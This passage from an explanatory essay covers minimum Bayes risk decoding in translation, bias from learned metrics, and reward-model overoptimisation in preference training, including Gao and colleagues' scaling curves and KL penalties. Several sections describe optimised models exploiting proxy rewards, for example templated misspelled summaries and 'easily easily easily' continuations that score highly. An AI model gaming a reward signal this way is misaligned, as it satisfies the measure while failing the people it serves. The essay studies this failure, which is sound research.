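Eikema and Aziz proposed minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding as a replacement for the search for the mode. The decoder draws n outputs y₁ to yₙ from the model and returns the candidate h that agrees best with them on average:

h* = argmax (1/n) Σ u(h, yᵢ)

The utility u(h, y) scores how good h would be if y were the reference translation. The same samples usually serve both as candidates and as stand-in references.

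Suppose a model gives an empty output a probability of 0.06 and divides the rest among twenty paraphrases of a good translation, at 0.047 each. The utility is 1 for identical texts, 0.8 for two different paraphrases, and 0 for a paraphrase and the empty output. With unlimited samples, the average utilities are

empty output: 0.06 × 1 = 0.06

any paraphrase: 0.047 × 1 + 19 × 0.047 × 0.8 = 0.76

The empty output is the single most probable output, but every paraphrase scores far higher because the other nineteen count in its favour. Even with only ten samples, the empty output wins if it is drawn at least five times, which happens less than twice in 10,000 attempts.

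If the utility is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, an output's average utility is just its probability, so MBR decoding becomes a search for the mode. Giving partial credit for similar texts answers the noise argument, because the outputs in a large group of good paraphrases raise each other's average utility and no longer lose to a single bad output. This protection fails if many samples share the same mistranslation, since they raise each other's average utility too.

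### Less probable translations with fewer errors

The utility can be BLEU, but newer metrics match human judgement more closely. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations, so they can score a translation highly even if it shares few words with the reference. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used several metrics as utilities for German and English news, with 1,000 samples per sentence. Nine professional translators marked the errors. A major error counted 5 points and most minor ones counted 1. The table shows the average total per segment for English–German.

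| Translation | Average log-probability | BLEU | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −38.0 | 31.5 | 0.39 |
| Beam search, beam size 4 | −11.5 | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | −11.2 | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF (shared character sequences) | −13.2 | 34.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi (similarity of word representations) | −11.4 | 34.2 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | −18.7 | 29.2 | 1.57 |
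| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | −24.4 | 25.4 | 1.66 |

Translations selected with either version of BLEURT had significantly fewer errors than those from beam search, although the model gave them much lower probabilities and their BLEU scores were lower. They closed about a quarter of the gap between beam search and the human translation. With the newer version, major errors in which a term did not suit its context fell from 151 to 98. BLEURT also did better than beam search for German–English, but there was little room for improvement because beam search already scored 0.35.

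One of the paper's examples shows why good wording can be improbable. A German sentence says an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something people could see coming. Beam search translates it word for word as "with announcement", with a log-probability of −2.82. One human translator wrote "on cue", and that version has a log-probability of −18.74. But less probable translations are not necessarily better. The newer BLEURT chose less probable translations than the older one did, without reducing errors, and YiSi's choices were about as probable as beam search's but had more errors.

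Two further experiments by Freitag and colleagues suggest that learned scores can also diverge from human judgement. When they drew the samples from a smaller model, MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but professional translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also tried two versions of COMET that score a translation against the source sentence, without a reference, and returned the top-scoring sample. Ratings were 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search, and some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. Some of the 1,000 samples are very bad, and a metric that overrates even one of them may select it. MBR decoding is less prone to this error because an unrelated sentence rarely resembles the other samples.

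### A guarantee and its conditions

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, derive a bound on how much MBR decoding can lose. They define regret as the gap in average utility, measured against the translations people would write, between the best possible output and the one the decoder returns. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W

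Here n is the number of samples, d is the number of dimensions in which the utility represents a text, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions. W is the smallest average distance that probability must move between texts to turn one distribution into the other, where similar texts are close together. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the first term and quarters the second. Only a better model reduces the third term, which is consistent with the smaller model's poor result above.

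The bound is loose at practical sizes. With 1,000 samples and 768 dimensions, a common size, the second term alone is about 2.6, while the utility never exceeds 1. The theorem therefore supports the general claim that more samples help but gives little information about any particular system. The proof also assumes that the best output is among the candidates, which sampling can't guarantee.

The more important assumption here is that the utility is an inner product: the metric turns each text into a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Ichihara and colleagues note that leading translation metrics such as COMET and MetricX don't work this way. They also consider a utility that only approximates the right one. The bound then gains a term proportional to the largest approximation error, which more samples can't remove. So the theory shows that the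 output will be close to the best by the chosen metric, but not whether people would agree with that metric.

### When people don't confirm the metric

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used professional raters to test this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and selected among them with various metrics. Greedy decoding averaged 1.58 on MetricX, a learned metric where lower is better, and selecting by MetricX cut this to 0.66. The selected translations also scored better than the greedy ones on XCOMET-XXL, another learned metric, at 85.5 against 82.3.

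The raters saw no such improvement. Across six language pairs with 400 segments each, selecting translations by any single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in four cases it was significantly worse. In Chinese–English user reviews, selecting by MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. In one Chinese sentence, a seller replies that an order has not gone out yet and could ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both chose a fluent English version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock.

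Selecting translations with one metric and evaluating them with another fails to check for this, though researchers had often assumed it would work. Learned metrics are trained on similar ratings and make some of the same mistakes, so a translation that exploits one metric tends to score well on the others, as the XCOMET-XXL scores show.

These results seem to contradict the 2021 study, in which BLEURT's choices had fewer errors. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the systems had changed in between. Earlier gains may have come mostly from better fluency and style, and by 2024 greedy decoding was so fluent that its output had fewer errors than the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. With little fluency left to gain, the loss in accuracy outweighed any improvement. This explanation is plausible but untested. The two studies also used different metrics and numbers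 of samples, and the later one had only one rater per translation.

Combining metrics worked better. The most successful method ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and returned the one with the best average rank. Raters found significantly fewer errors in its choices than in greedy translations, and it was the best method for five of the six language pairs. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the metrics make, but it can help when they disagree. For example, two other metrics in the study scored the out-of-stock translation below the greedy version.

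*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) measured the inflation for five utilities and three variants of MBR decoding. In English–German translation with 256 candidates, selecting by COMET raised COMET by 8.0 points and BLEURT by 3.3, but lowered BLEU by 0.5. Selecting by BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 and COMET by 2.0, but lowered BLEU by 1.4. The other variants followed the same pattern, including one that weights samples by the model's own probabilities.

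Soetedjo and colleagues call this overfitting, but the effect in their figures is milder than the harm that Kovacs and colleagues found. Standard MBR decoding with 256 stand-in references raised the average standardised score on the metrics it did not select for, whichever utility it used. They also argue that a larger search gives the decoder more chances to exploit a metric, but their main experiment doesn't test this because it kept the number of candidates at 256 and changed only the number of references. More references improved scores on almost every metric. The study reports no human ratings, and given the 2024 results, agreement among metrics is weak evidence of quality.

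Their remedy is to put the utilities of all candidates against all references in a matrix and keep only its strongest patterns, assuming that real agreement is broad and a metric's quirks are scattered. They report gains on a range of other metrics when the utility is a neural metric, and less success with metrics that count overlapping words or characters.

### Reward models pushed too far

Reward models are subject to much stronger optimisation than translation metrics, because reinforcement learning can move a model towards outputs it would never have sampled before. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation models against one reward model, with different strengths of optimisation, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers liked them less while the reward model's predicted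 preference stayed high, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

The most heavily optimised summaries look nothing like the outputs of a search for the mode. The summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with "pls halp". Summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a jealous partner follow almost the same template, with the same misspellings. Presumably the reward model had learned from ordinary summaries to favour mentions of a person, a complaint and a request for advice, and its training data had no examples of labelers rejecting a text that crammed them all in like this.

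Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n selection with both the reward models and ROUGE, an older score that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. A score learned from people therefore allows more selection before quality starts to fall.

#### The shape of the curve

Human labels are too expensive for mapping this decline in detail. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

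best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The second curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

The next table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and converts divergence into numbers of samples with the standard best-of-n formula.

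| KL divergence (nats) | Samples drawn | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so with constants like these, losing the whole gain would take impractically many samples. But in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning also needs much more divergence to achieve the same gain. When plotted against the smaller reward model's score, the curves for the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

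The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held at n = 60,000. They interpret α partly as a measure of regressional failure, since noise in the reward model makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the measured one. They attribute most of β to extremal failure. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores kept tracking the gold reward further into optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not exploit the reward model any more.

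The gold reward is itself a model, so these curves leave out one source of error, the difference between its score and what people want.

### What later work has changed

Direct alignment methods train the language model directly on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods decline in the same way even without a separate reward model, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their results when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold reward. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

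Fresh labels help more. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers retrain the reward model k times along the way. Each round covers a distance of d/k, so the total is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add together. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes a related approach and corrects the reward model as the language model's outputs shift. Its method reached a higher gold reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, even after the researchers tuned the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

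Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If rewards under the starting model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K allows a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The smallest such bound, at t = √(2K)/σ, is σ√(2K). A similar argument limits what M comparisons can reveal about which responses are best. Together the two limits give a gain that grows roughly as

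√(min(log M, K))

Optimising beyond a divergence of about log M brings no further gain. Squaring the number of comparisons, say from 300 to 90,000, raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced human judges, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while growth with the square root of M explained 80.3%. Growth with log M itself explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The curve kept its shape when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

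The theory describes the best any reward model could do with the data, and that best case levels off but never falls. A decline requires a reward model that gives unfamiliar outputs confident but wrong scores. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which developers could do in practice only by collecting more human judgements.

### Log-probability as a restraint

Preference training still uses log-probability, but as part of a penalty for departing from the original model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) takes this penalty from earlier work on dialogue and subtracts it from a learned reward. If p is the original model and q the one in training, the penalty for an output y is β log(q(y)/p(y)). Subtracting it rewards both variety and text that is probable under the original model. With no learned reward,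 the best q is p itself, so the penalty favours ordinary text without pushing the model to produce only the most probable text.

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone without a penalty for drifting from the original model, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward. The model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive on average. Adding a bonus for entropy alone still produced gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", with the same average score. The reward therefore also needed the original model's log-probability. In their experiments with human labels, they asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

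A modest change in the penalty, β, can turn a useful model into a broken one. Suppose a gibberish summary has a learned reward 5 points higher than a sensible one, but its log-probability under the original model is 90 nats lower. After ideal training, the log-odds of the gibberish against the sensible summary are −90 + 5/β. If β is 0.1, the log-odds are −40 and the model almost never produces the gibberish. If β is 0.05, they are +10 and the model almost always produces the gibberish instead of the sensible summary.

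Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised model had a divergence of about 250 from the original model. Divergence is the trained model's log-probability minus the original model's, averaged over the trained model's outputs. The trained model's log-probability can't exceed zero, so the original model must have given these summaries an average log-probability of −250 or lower. If they kept to the task's limit of 48 tokens, that is below −5 per token. The nonsensical Falcons continuation described earlier was at −5.9. Over-optimised summaries therefore lie at the low end of the range, where log-probability does distinguish gibberish from sensible text.

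Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. It made training settle earlier, so its effect resembled stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Where each score fails

Log-probability and learned scores tend to fail in opposite ways. Strong selection by log-probability leads to text that is easy for the model to predict because it is too short, copied or repetitive, whereas strong optimisation of a reward model can lead to text that the original model would almost never write. Log-probability tended to be higher for shorter summaries, as described earlier, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model tended to give longer ones higher scores. When people edited a summary to improve it and also made it shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human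 evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Among ordinary outputs, the learned score is the better guide, as labelers' choices between the preference-trained model's summaries showed.

The two scores have opposite weaknesses, so they are useful together, but some failures get past both. The translation about the item out of stock was one of 128 ordinary samples from the model, so it was fluent and not especially improbable, and two learned metrics preferred it. A penalty based on log-probability gives no grounds for rejecting such a sentence. But the penalty does lower the score of "on cue", which is about 16 nats less probable than the literal translation that beam search produced.
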